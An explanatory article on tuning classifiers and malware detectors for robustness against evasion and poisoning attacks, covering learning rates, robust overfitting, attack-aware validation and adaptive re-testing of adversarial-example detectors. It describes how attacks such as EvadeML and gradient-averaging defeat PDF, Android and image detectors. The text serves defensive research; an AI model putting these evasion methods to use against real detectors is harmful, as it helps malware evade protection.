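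Momentum and random batches shift this limit, but training tends to stay near it, a phenomenon called the edge of stability (*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026). A large learning rate therefore favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Noise from small batches has a similar effect, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) matters more than either number alone.

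### From flat minima to smooth responses

An evasion attacker changes the input and can't touch the weights, so flatness matters here only if it carries over from one to the other. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, show why it should. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁, so the output f depends on x only through the product W₁x. Let s be the gradient of f with respect to that product. The gradient with respect to W₁ then has length ‖s‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x has length at most ‖W₁‖‖s‖. Eliminating s gives

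‖gradient in x‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖gradient in W₁‖

If ‖W₁‖ is 2, ‖x‖ is 10 and the weight gradient has length 5, the input gradient has length at most 1. When a network trained with squared loss fits every training sample exactly, the average squared weight gradient equals the sum of the loss's curvatures at that minimum. Flat minima therefore also have small input gradients, at least at the training samples. In experiments with two networks, Ma and Ying found that the weight and input gradients were strongly correlated, and that large learning rates and small batches tended to make both small.

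Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, prove that a larger learning rate lowers input curvature on average, meaning that the input gradient changes more slowly as the input moves. They assume that training is stable and has nearly converged, and that a certain signal-to-noise ratio in the layers doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. Their experiments concern the robustness of explanations for a network's decisions, so they don't show that the decisions themselves are harder to change.

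### One learning rate and two attackers

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) tested how training settings affect a network's robustness to two attackers. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 test images. Both attackers could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and neither could see inside the network.

Without contacting the target beforehand, the first attacker altered each image to fool ten substitute networks of various architectures, all trained with default settings, and then sent it to the target. The second attacker could query the target 500 times per image and see its scores. This attacker altered square patches at random and kept the changes that helped.

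The table shows results for one network, with the other three settings at their defaults. Each figure is the percentage of images the network classified correctly.

| Learning rate | Clean images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.0008 | 87 | 39 | 21 |
| 0.002 | 91 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.08 | 95 | 0 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 |

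A defender who tuned on clean validation data would choose a rate of 0.08 or 0.1, and at either rate the transfer attack fools the network on nearly every image. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 reduces clean accuracy by 12 points and raises accuracy under the transfer attack by 48 points, but it halves accuracy under the query attack. A defender who wanted the highest accuracy under the worse of the two attacks would choose 0.0008 and lose eight points of accuracy on clean images.

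Small differences in the last column mean little. The extended version of the paper, *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), includes the default configuration in four sweeps, and that configuration's accuracy under the query attack ranges from 26% to 34%, even though each figure is an average of three runs. The gap between 29% and 26% is therefore too small to break the tie between the two best clean settings. The fall to 13% at the lowest rate is too large for this noise to explain.

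On ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 classes, lowering the learning rate had effects in the same directions, but the trade-off was worse. Reducing the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 47% and accuracy under the query attack from 34% to 12%.

### Why the attackers favour opposite settings

A transfer attack changes an image in a direction that raises the loss of substitute models. The changed image will probably fool the target too if the target's gradient points in a similar direction. Zimmer and Karame compared the input gradients of a substitute trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with those of targets trained at various rates. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.25 at high rates and approached 0 at low ones. The curvature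 of the loss with respect to the inputs rose as the learning rate fell, as the theory predicts.

They also derive an upper bound on how often an attack transfers, and argue that a less smooth target lowers it. In their formula, however, greater curvature in the target raises the bound if nothing else changes. The bound falls only because gradient similarity also falls, which they established by measurement. The case for using low learning rates against transfer attacks therefore depends more on the experiments than on the theorem.

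The query attacker doesn't need the substitutes to resemble the target, and high curvature helps this attacker. Suppose the loss at an image must rise by c before the network's answer changes. Let G be the length of the input gradient and σ the greatest curvature. Zimmer and Karame use an earlier result that the necessary change has a length of at least

c/G − 2σc²/G³

With c = 1 and G = 10, this minimum is 0.08 when σ is 10 and 0.02 when σ is 40. A smoother network therefore raises the minimum change an attacker has to make.

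A low learning rate also makes many evading images harder to find without removing them. At a rate of 0.0001, the network classified 48% of images correctly under the transfer attack but only 13% under the query attack with the same budget. For at least about a third of the images, then, an evading version existed within the budget and the transfer attack missed it. Similarly, with large values of gamma, the attack stalled and made the detector look stronger than it was.

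### Changing all four settings together

The other settings had less regular effects on the single network. Lowering weight decay from the default of 0.0005 to 0.000004 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 41%, but 0.000002 gave 27% and 0.000008 gave 18%. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised accuracy under the same attack to 27%. Changing momentum between 0.8 and 0.95 made almost no difference. Zimmer and Karame conclude that more weight decay helps against query attacks, but for the single network, accuracy under the query attack was only 16% at the largest value they tried, 0.01, compared with 28% at the default. That value also reduced clean accuracy to 79%, so this network was probably too heavily regularised to work well.

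Zimmer and Karame then ran a multi-objective search over 100 configurations, scoring each by its clean accuracy and by the lower of its two accuracies under attack. They chose the most robust configuration whose clean accuracy was within five points of the baseline. With a single network, this configuration scored 87% on clean images, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. The network trained with the learning rate of 0.0008 had the same clean accuracy but scored only 39% under the transfer attack and 21% under the query attack.

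The search selected a learning rate of 0.129, slightly higher than the default, with a batch size of 1,024 and a weight decay of about 0.00002. The ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) was about a sixth of its default value, and the product of learning rate and weight decay (ηλ) was about an eighteenth. A defender therefore can't judge a network's smoothness from its learning rate alone. The scores for the selected settings are probably somewhat too high, as in any search.

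A defender can also train several networks and average their outputs. When Zimmer and Karame split the training data at random among five networks and kept the default settings, accuracy was 89% on clean data and 45% under both the transfer attack and the query attack. Tuning raised accuracy under the transfer attack to 62% but left accuracy under the query attack about the same. Under the transfer attack, splitting the data improved accuracy nearly as much as tuning a single network did.

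### Adversarial training and the attacks left out

Adversarial training is the main alternative to tuning. The defender attacks the training samples at every step and trains the network on the altered versions. In Zimmer and Karame's comparison, the adversarially trained network scored 86% on clean images, 69% under the transfer attack and 68% under the query attack. The tuned single network scored one percentage point higher on clean images, but 18 points lower under the transfer attack and 38 points lower under the query attack. Another defence, which needs little computation, applies JPEG compression to each image before classifying it. The tuned network scored 16 points higher than this defence under the transfer attack and the same under the query attack.

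The argument for tuning is that it takes less compute. Adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model, while the tuned configurations needed an average of 41 passes through the data, compared with 186 for the default. But finding those configurations took 100 training runs for each type of system, and a defender with a different dataset would have to repeat the search. On these numbers, adversarial training is the better choice for a defender with enough compute.

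Neither attack used the target's own gradients, so the results don't show how far its accuracy could fall against an attacker with perfect knowledge. Earlier work suggests that it would fall very low. When Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) attacked an ordinarily trained network through its gradients in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, its accuracy on images of house numbers fell from 99.3% to 0.4%. Burkard and Lagesse (2019) had already concluded in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* that hyperparameters affect resistance but can't prevent evasion by themselves.

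The experiments also leave out stronger black-box attackers. An attacker could make more than 500 queries, start from a transferred image and improve it with queries, or train substitutes at the target's low learning rate. Matching the learning rate might not help, since two networks with sharp minima may also have gradients that differ from each other.

### When to stop training

The number of epochs, or passes through the training data, is also a hyperparameter. Defenders usually save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each epoch and keep the one with the best validation score. Which checkpoint they keep seldom matters much in ordinary training, because longer training rarely harms clean accuracy, but in adversarial training it can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

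Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), the same kind of step-by-step gradient attack that Biggio and colleagues used on PDF detectors, with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. The error rate on attacked test images reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its starting value. It rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the error on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

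Clean test error moved the other way, falling from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. Choosing between those two checkpoints by clean error would therefore favor the final one, whose error is half a point lower on clean images but 8.2 points higher under attack. On ImageNet, however, clean error rose along with attacked error, so clean validation would at least have given a reason not to choose the final network.

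Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, weight penalties and altered training images, and none of these by itself did better than stopping early. Using a smaller network than the one above, they then held out 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error on them. On the test set, this checkpoint's error under attack was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint of the run. Attacking the held-out images each epoch adds only about 2% to the computation needed to attack the other 49,000.

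Robust overfitting is still common. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. They trained each network for 100 epochs and chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under attack on a small validation set, which they acknowledge may bias the choice. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for networks trained and attacked at a budget of 8/255. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, AdamW adapts the step size for each weight, and Muon evens out the size of its updates across directions.

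| Network and optimiser | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint (%) | Clean accuracy, last checkpoint (%) | Attacked accuracy, best checkpoint (%) | Attacked accuracy, last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, SGD | 80.0 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 37.2 |
| Wide ResNet, AdamW | 69.9 | 72.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Wide ResNet, Muon | 83.2 | 86.0 | 46.7 | 43.8 |
| Large vision transformer, SGD | 70.2 | 72.3 | 34.3 | 25.6 |

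In every row, clean accuracy rises and accuracy under attack falls. The ranking of the optimisers also depends on the checkpoint. On the Wide ResNet, SGD does better than AdamW at the best checkpoint but worse at the last.

Some training methods reduce robust overfitting. Yan and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which explicitly searches for flat minima and computes two gradients per step. With the Wide ResNet and the same budget, its accuracy under attack was 46.1% at the best checkpoint and 46.2% at the last, though accuracy did decline with some other training attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports another method whose best and last checkpoints perform alike. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds much milder overfitting with an attack budget of 2/255 than with 8/255. *Toward Understanding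 Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training and considers early stopping only a partial remedy.

### Which attack to use for choosing a checkpoint

Validating with one kind of attack can miss a large drop in accuracy under another. Yan and colleagues used Muon to train a larger Wide ResNet against two kinds of attack, one with a cap on the largest change to any pixel and the other with a cap on the sum of all changes. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 37.9% under the first attack and from 47.7% to 11.1% under the second, while accuracy on clean data rose by ten percentage points.

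The validation attack may also need to be stronger than the training attack. Some defenders save time by training against a single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes one such run in which accuracy on validation images under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still resisted the single-step attack. Unlike robust overfitting, this failure also appears on the training images if the defender attacks them with more steps. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) sensibly uses a multi-step attack on validation images at every epoch to choose the checkpoint, and stronger attacks for the final evaluation.

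Checkpoint choice can distort comparisons between real detectors even when nobody is trying to evade them. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) compares ten intrusion detectors built on a graph neural network with ten built on a simpler linear encoder, all of which learn from records of activity on a computer. The graph networks appeared far better when the researchers picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss on benign validation data, but the two groups' averages were much closer when the researchers used the last checkpoint for every model. For six of the ten linear models, the benign-loss rule had selected the first checkpoint, saved after a single pass through the data.

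A defender who can't give up much clean accuracy can limit how far it may drop and choose the most robust checkpoint within that limit. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) uses this rule for networks that recognise locations from photographs, and keeps the original network if no checkpoint meets the limit. Because the rule uses validation data, the drop on test data can still exceed the limit, so the paper reports clean accuracy alongside every robust result. In the CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues, allowing half a point more clean error than the final network had would have admitted the most robust checkpoint.

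## Adding simulated attacks to the validation folds

Rice and colleagues attacked held-out images to help decide when to stop training, and a defender can use the same method to choose C, gamma or any other hyperparameter. In this attack-aware validation, the defender runs ordinary cross-validation but scores each setting twice, once on the held-out samples as collected and once after a simulated attacker has altered the malicious ones. This takes more computation than a search on clean data alone, and the defender has to decide what the attacker can do and how much detection on clean data is worth giving up.

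### The procedure

For every setting in the grid, the defender takes each fold in turn and follows these steps:

1. Train the detector on the other folds, with no altered samples.
2. Set the threshold on the held-out benign samples, for example at a 1% false positive rate, and measure the detection rate on the unaltered malicious samples. This is the clean score, A.
3. For each budget m from 1 to M, alter every held-out malicious sample with the m or fewer changes that most lower this detector's score.
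4. Measure the detection rate at each budget with the same threshold. The average of the M rates is the security score, S.

The defender then averages A and S over the folds and combines them. Suppose a fold holds 200 malicious files, and the detector catches 192 of them unaltered, so A is 0.96. The detector catches 170 when the attacker can make one change, 130 with two changes, 84 with three and 56 with four. Those detection rates are 0.85, 0.65, 0.42 and 0.28, and S is their average, 0.55.

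The defender has to rerun the attack from scratch against each trained detector. Files altered against one setting and reused for the whole grid would be a static attack set, and would make the other settings look safer than they are. The defender also keeps the altered files out of the training folds, because training on them would be adversarial training, a separate defence.

The procedure works equally well with a split by date. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a study of Android malware detection, trains on apps from 2021 and uses the first half of 2022 as its validation period. A defender using that split would alter only the malicious apps from 2022.

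*More Is Never Less* reports the share of detected malware that evades detection after an attack. This rate can mislead a search for the best setting. If one setting detects 98% of malware and the attack defeats half of that, 49% is still caught. If another detects 60% and the attack defeats 40% of that, only 36% is caught, yet its attack success rate is lower. *REPLICANT* (2026), which compares attacks on Android detectors, uses only malware that every classifier detects when unaltered, so that differences reflect the attack. If a large grid search used the same filter, the weakest setting would largely determine which samples were left. S avoids both problems because it counts every malicious sample, including those the detector misses without any attack.

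### When the attacker can also alter the training data

To simulate poisoning, the defender has to alter the training folds too. Biggio and colleagues give a resampling method that covers both cases. It labels each sample as legitimate or malicious and as altered or unaltered. To build a training or test set, the defender draws a class, decides at random whether the sample will be altered, using a probability chosen for that class, and picks a sample at random from the matching pool. Ordinary cross-validation supplies the unaltered pools, and the simulated attack supplies the altered ones.

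To simulate pure evasion, the defender alters every malicious test sample and no training samples. For poisoning, the defender adds altered samples to the training set and repeats the search with different shares of altered samples. In their intrusion detection example, Biggio and colleagues tested shares up to half the training set, reasoning that an attacker is unlikely to control the majority. In that experiment, poisoning reversed the ranking of two values of gamma on clean data.

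In some poisoning attacks, the attacker designs each new sample against the current training set. The defender then has to add the samples one at a time, which makes the search much slower.

*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to models trained jointly by many participants, some of whom may be attackers. It scores each setting by the model's accuracy on the main task and by how often an attacker's hidden trigger works.

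### The Android malware experiment

Demontis and colleagues used attack-aware validation to choose the weight limits for their linear Android detector. They looked for the setting with the highest value of

A + λS

where λ is the weight given to security. The data were 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs, they drew 60,000 apps at random, trained on half of them, and gave the other half to a simulated attacker who needed data for a substitute detector. The remaining apps were the test set. The features recorded whether an app contained a given permission, system call, network address and so on. Out of more than a million, the researchers kept the 10,000 that best separated the classes.

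Preliminary runs showed that C had little effect on clean accuracy, except at high values, which caused overfitting. The researchers therefore fixed C at 1 for every detector. They then tested nine combinations of weight limits, with an upper limit of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 and a lower limit of −0.1, −0.5 or −1. They chose among these by five-fold cross-validation with λ = 0.01, using the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate for both A and S. The simulated attacker knew every weight and could add any feature, but could remove features only from the app's code, not from its manifest, the file that declares permissions and components.

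In the final test, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker altered two features. The bounded detector's rate didn't fall that far until the attacker had altered fifteen. Demontis and colleagues call this about a tenfold improvement, although the two figures give a ratio of 7.5.

The chosen limits allowed larger weights on signs of malware than on signs of a benign app, so the attacker mostly had to remove features. Removing features is harder than adding them, as with PDFs. An attacker can add a web address in a method that never runs, but hiding a system call means encrypting the code that uses it, and a mistake can stop the app from working. The simulation treated both kinds of change as equally hard, so the bounded detector's real advantage may be larger than the measured one.

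The researchers report that performance on unaltered apps worsened slightly, but they plot the drop without stating a figure. An average of 50 SVMs did best on clean data, catching more than 96% of malware, and the standard and bounded SVMs were slightly behind. The choice of λ also limits the drop. Since S can't exceed 1, λS can't exceed 0.01, so the winning limits can't have a clean validation score more than one percentage point below the best of the nine.

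The experiment is good evidence for limiting the weights, but weaker evidence for attack-aware validation. It doesn't include a bounded detector whose limits were chosen for performance on clean data alone, so we can't tell how much the simulated attacks contributed to the choice. The experiment also fixes C because it hardly affects clean accuracy, which is the reasoning that attack-aware validation is supposed to replace. C can matter a good deal under attack, as it did in Han and Rubinstein's tests on handwritten digits. A defender repeating the Android search should include C in the grid and split the apps by date.

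### What the weight means

Suppose setting 1 has A = 0.960 and S = 0.20, and setting 2 has A = 0.955 and S = 0.60. With λ = 0.01, setting 1 scores higher, 0.962 to 0.961, even though setting 2 catches three times as much altered malware. The two settings tie when λ equals the difference in clean scores divided by the difference in security scores, 0.005/0.40 = 0.0125, and setting 2 scores higher when λ is above that value.

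A lead of 0.001 is also tiny compared with the noise. Each training set in the Android experiment contained about 1,330 malicious apps, so this lead amounts to one or two apps.

The earlier formula for a mixture of altered and unaltered inputs offers a way to choose λ. If attackers alter a share a of malicious inputs, and their budgets are spread evenly from 1 to M, the detector catches (1 − a)A + aS of all malware. Dividing by 1 − a doesn't change which setting wins, and it gives

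A + [a/(1 − a)] S

So λ = 0.01 is the right weight if attackers alter about 1% of malicious inputs. The two settings tie when attackers alter about 1.2%. If they alter 10%, λ should be 0.11, and setting 2 catches 92% of all malware while setting 1 catches 88%. Demontis and colleagues chose 0.01 to protect clean detection and didn't intend it as a forecast of how many inputs attackers would alter. Since attackers adapt, 1% is probably too low a long-run assumption for most detectors.

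A weight on robustness that suits one dataset may not suit another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) varies the balance between clean and attacked performance while training image classifiers. A weight of 8/9 worked well for two datasets of everyday images. For images of house numbers, a larger weight increased robustness with little loss of clean performance.

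### Three ways to combine the scores

The table adds two more invented settings to the example.

| Setting | A | S | A + 0.01S | A + 0.05S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.20 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.60 | 0.961 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.30 | 0.961 | 0.973 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 0.50 | 0.959 | 0.979 |

A weighted sum always produces a winner, but some reasonable settings cannot win at any value of λ. Setting 3, for example, beats setting 1 only when λ is above 0.02 and beats setting 2 only when λ is below 0.01.

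The defender could instead set a limit on how far the detection rate on clean data may fall, then choose the most secure setting within that limit. A limit of 0.3 percentage points leads to setting 3, and a limit of 0.5 points leads to setting 2. A limit is easier to explain to the people who run the detector because it is in the same units as the detection rate they already watch.

Duesterwald and colleagues tuned adversarial training on images of house numbers, using an allowance to limit the drop in clean accuracy. They varied the size of the training attacks and the share of each batch that was attacked. Without that limit, the most robust of 50 settings classified 40.0% of attacked images correctly but only 70.9% of clean ones. With an allowance of 14 points, the search found a setting that classified 38.3% of attacked images and 85.6% of clean ones correctly, a loss of 1.7 points under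 attack and a gain of 14.7 on clean images. With very tight allowances, random search and a model-guided search sometimes found no acceptable setting, so the researchers recommend repeating the searches.

In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) accept any setting that keeps at least 90% of the original clean accuracy. For a detector that catches 96% of malware, the same rule would allow detection to fall to 86.4%, which is probably too low.

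The defender can also find every setting worth considering before choosing one. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) defines one setting as dominating another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Setting 2 dominates setting 4, so the defender can discard setting 4 whatever the weight or allowance. The other three settings form the Pareto front, where improving one score means worsening the other.

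Comparing every pair of settings is enough to find the front in a small grid. Larger searches often use NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm. It starts with a random population of settings, favours those that few others dominate, and mixes and mutates them to make the next generation. Among equally good settings, it favours those far from their neighbours, which keeps the front spread out. The search in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* used a population of 20 for five generations. Zimmer and Karame then applied their allowance to the resulting front.

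Looking at the whole front can also change which method seems best. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned networks for certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the budget. Earlier papers had mostly reported one setting per method. Their search found settings that dominated nearly all of these, and one older method gained almost six points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Uneven tuning had produced much of the apparent progress between methods.

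### Choosing the budget

The choice of M, the largest budget, can change which setting scores highest. Suppose one setting detects 90% of malware for up to five changes and 10% after that, while another detects 60% at every budget up to twenty. Their security scores are 0.90 and 0.60 with M = 5, but 0.30 and 0.60 with M = 20. The defender should look at the full curves before trusting the average, and check whether the highest-scoring setting changes when M is halved or doubled.

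A sensible upper limit on the number of simulated changes is the point where more would break the malware or make it conspicuous. Testing beyond the point where every setting fails adds little. Demontis and colleagues found that after many changes, an attacker who imitated benign apps produced malware with almost the same features as real benign apps, so no setting can separate the two classes at that point.

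Preparing for a stronger attacker can also make a detector worse on clean files. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How Robust is Robust ML?*, retrained a PDF detector on simulated attacks and varied the penalty for each change the attacker made. Reducing the penalty to a tenth made the detector slightly more robust but noticeably worse on clean files.

### Changing features or changing files

Simulating an attack on a list of numbers is much easier than simulating one on a working file, but the altered numbers may describe a file that can't exist. Adding an object to a PDF, for instance, makes the file bigger, so an attacker can't add the object and reduce the file's size at the same time. A large change in the numbers can also be easier to make than a small one. Tong and colleagues point out that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing without affecting the malware, whereas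 removing one JavaScript tag may disable it.

They measured how much this matters with EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs and runs each result in a sandbox to check that it is still malicious. The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector. All the detectors are SVMs with RBF kernels. SL2013 and Hidost use the document's structure, and PDFRate uses its content and metadata.

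| Detector | Original | Retrained on feature changes | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 99 |
| PDFRate | 2 | 100 | 96 |

Feature changes were a good substitute for real attacks on PDFRate but a poor one for attacks on the structural detectors. Tong and colleagues narrowed the gap by identifying features that an attacker can't change alone without breaking the malware. SL2013 had eight of these among its features, which numbered about 6,000. Retraining on feature changes that left such features untouched raised SL2013's figure to 87% and Hidost's to 100%.

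Converting PDFRate's features to present-or-absent values had an even larger effect. That version resisted EvadeML on all 100 files without retraining. How a detector represents its inputs can therefore matter more than any hyperparameter, so it makes sense to include that choice in the search.

These experiments retrained detectors and didn't choose hyperparameters. Choosing hyperparameters is easier, because the simulated attack only has to rank the settings correctly. A defender can check the ranking by running a real attack on a few settings from different parts of the grid. According to *DeepTrust* (2025), a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors tested entries against changes to features, changes to actual apps, and drift over time.

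### Computing cost and quick screening

Simulating the attack on a linear detector with present-or-absent features takes almost no computation. The attacker changes features in order of their weights, as in the spam experiment, so one pass through the features gives the whole curve.

Other detectors need a search for every file. With 1,000 malicious files and a grid of 169 settings, each file is held out once per setting, which makes 169,000 attacks. At one second each, they would take 47 hours. EvadeML tries up to 48 variants in each of 20 generations, so 169,000 EvadeML attacks could require 162 million sandbox runs. Tong and colleagues used only 40 malicious files when they retrained with EvadeML.

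The usual solution is to screen the grid with a fast attack and run the slower, stronger one only on the settings that score best. The fast attack can safely rule out settings because a strong attacker could use it as well, so a setting's score under the fast attack is an upper limit on its score under the strong one. If the fast attack reduces one setting's S to 0.30, and another setting with an equal clean score keeps 0.45 under the strong attack, the defender can drop the first.

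Ranking the surviving settings by the fast attack is much riskier. A setting with a large gamma may do well only because a simple gradient attack stalls on it, and the ranking would then favour the settings with the most gradient masking. Attias and colleagues suggest screening with random noise, because they found that settings that did well against noise tended to do well against other attacks. They describe those experiments as limited, and their method gave no protection against SimBA, which makes one small change at a time and keeps those that lower the network's confidence.

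Kaulen and colleagues instead searched with quick proof methods, which can only underestimate certified accuracy, and then ran the slow, complete method on representatives of the resulting front. Reducing the time limit for each proof from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut the checking time for one method from 1,311 hours to 208 and left the front unchanged. Trying fewer settings did more harm, so a defender short of computing time should probably shorten the final checks before shrinking the search.

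They also measured the effect of tuning on the test set, a common practice in their field. The fronts tuned that way looked better in every case than those tuned on separate validation data, so published results had been too optimistic. The winner's security score S is likewise too high on average, so the defender needs to attack the final detector again with malware that played no part in the search.

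### Attacks that nobody foresaw

The defender can't know what future attackers will do, so a search against simulated attacks may prepare the detector for the wrong ones. Biggio and colleagues agree that the defender can't predict attacks, and propose a what-if analysis in which the defender assumes a particular attacker and measures how the detector would perform.

Clean validation also makes an assumption about attackers, which is that they change nothing. That is one of the less likely cases when a detector blocks real attacks. A rough simulation can be inaccurate and still improve on clean validation if it ranks the settings better than the clean score does.

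The Android experiment offers some support for this. Demontis and colleagues chose the weight limits using only an attacker with perfect knowledge. They then tested the detectors on malware disguised by a commercial tool that makes apps harder to analyse but wasn't designed to evade these detectors. The bounded detector typically caught more of this malware than the standard SVM, although every detector caught at least 90% at a 1% false positive rate. Evenly spread weights help whenever an attack disturbs a few important features, whatever the attack's purpose.

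The benefit is less certain when the simulated attack exploits a weakness that other attacks don't. After retraining on EvadeML, SL2013 resisted it on 96% of files, but on only 25% when the attack instead hid malicious code inside benign documents. Scoring each setting by its worst result over several attacks, as Zimmer and Karame did with two, reduces the risk of tuning to just one.

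## Testing a tuned defence against an attacker who knows it

A search against simulated attacks produces a setting and a security score for it. The defender can't use that score as the final result, even after measuring it again on new malware, because the search tends to pick settings that happen to resist the attack used in tuning, and a better attack may evade the detector easily.

### Why the tuning attack can't be the test

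For a simulated attack to succeed on a given file, an evading version of the file has to exist within the attack budget, and the attack has to find it. Let e be the share of malicious files that have an evading version, and f the share of those versions that the attack finds. If the detector catches every unaltered file, its detection rate under attack is

1 − e × f

A search can raise this rate by lowering e, which makes the detector harder to evade, or by lowering f, which only makes this one attack less effective. The score looks the same in both cases.

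In the invented example below, two settings each catch all 200 malicious files before any attack. The search used the weak attack. The strong attack finds 95% of the evading versions under either setting.

| Setting | Files with an evading version | Found by weak attack | Found by strong attack | Detection under weak attack | Detection under strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 76 | 64% | 62% |
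| B | 160 | 40 | 152 | 80% | 24% |

The search picks B by 16 points, but B loses to A by 38 points under the strong attack. Running the weak attack on 200 new files wouldn't reveal the mistake, because B would again score about 80%. New files correct for luck in the choice of samples, not for the weakness of the attack. Adding more settings to the grid makes the problem worse, since it raises the chance that one of them has a very low f.

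A low f often comes from gradient masking, which stalled the plain attack on the PDF detector. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined an extreme case, an image classifier whose layers keep only their largest values and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to where evading images lie.

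The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined this idea with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 0.16% with an attack that averages the slope over many nearby points. Adversarial training alone leaves the same type of network with more than 40%, so adding the defence made the network less robust. The share of values that survive is a hyperparameter, and the re-test set it to 10% because the designers had reported their strongest results there. That setting may well have looked best because the original attacks got stuck on it most often.

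### Ten detectors re-examined

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from detectors of adversarial images, which are images altered to fool a classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten of these detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They first ran a strong attack on the classifier alone, simulating an attacker unaware of the detector. They then attacked the classifier and detector together and, where it made sense, also simulated an attacker with limited knowledge.

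Several of the ten had done very well against two early, fairly weak attacks. The table shows what happened to three of them. The last column gives the average change to the image that the attack needed, compared with the change needed against an unprotected classifier.

| Detector | Early attacks caught | Strong attack caught, attacker unaware | Attack aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra class for altered images (MNIST) | Nearly 100% | 98.5% | Always succeeds, with a 10% larger change |
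| Second network that reads the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 99% | 81%, with 28% false positives | Succeeds, with a 34% larger change |
| Disagreement between randomised runs of the classifier (MNIST) | 96%, with under 1% false positives | 75% | Succeeds 98% of the time, with an 80% larger change |

The first detector learned from altered images and could recognise new ones made in the same way, so it would have scored well on an ordinary held-out test. But it gave almost no protection against an attacker who took it into account. Even an attacker who had only half of the training data and trained a substitute on that half succeeded 98% of the time.

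The third detector held up best. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They worked out that the quantity they were minimising varied too much in scale for the search to make progress, so they replaced it. A defender who stopped after the first attack could truthfully have reported a good result from an adaptive evaluation.

Another detector relied on a real statistical difference between clean and altered MNIST images. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in clean digits and slightly above zero after most attacks. An attacker can avoid creating this difference by leaving the border unchanged, and the difference doesn't exist on CIFAR-10.

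One defence reduces each image to its K most important components before classifying it. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions, and fooling the one with K = 25 took nearly three times as much change to the image as fooling the one with all 784 components. However, an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool than any of them and more accurate on clean images. A search over K would have found the best version of this defence without showing that it wasn't worth using, which is a good reason to include an undefended model in every comparison.

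Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports successful attacks on several combinations of detectors, which were not significantly harder to evade than their individual parts.

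### A detector tuned on known attacks

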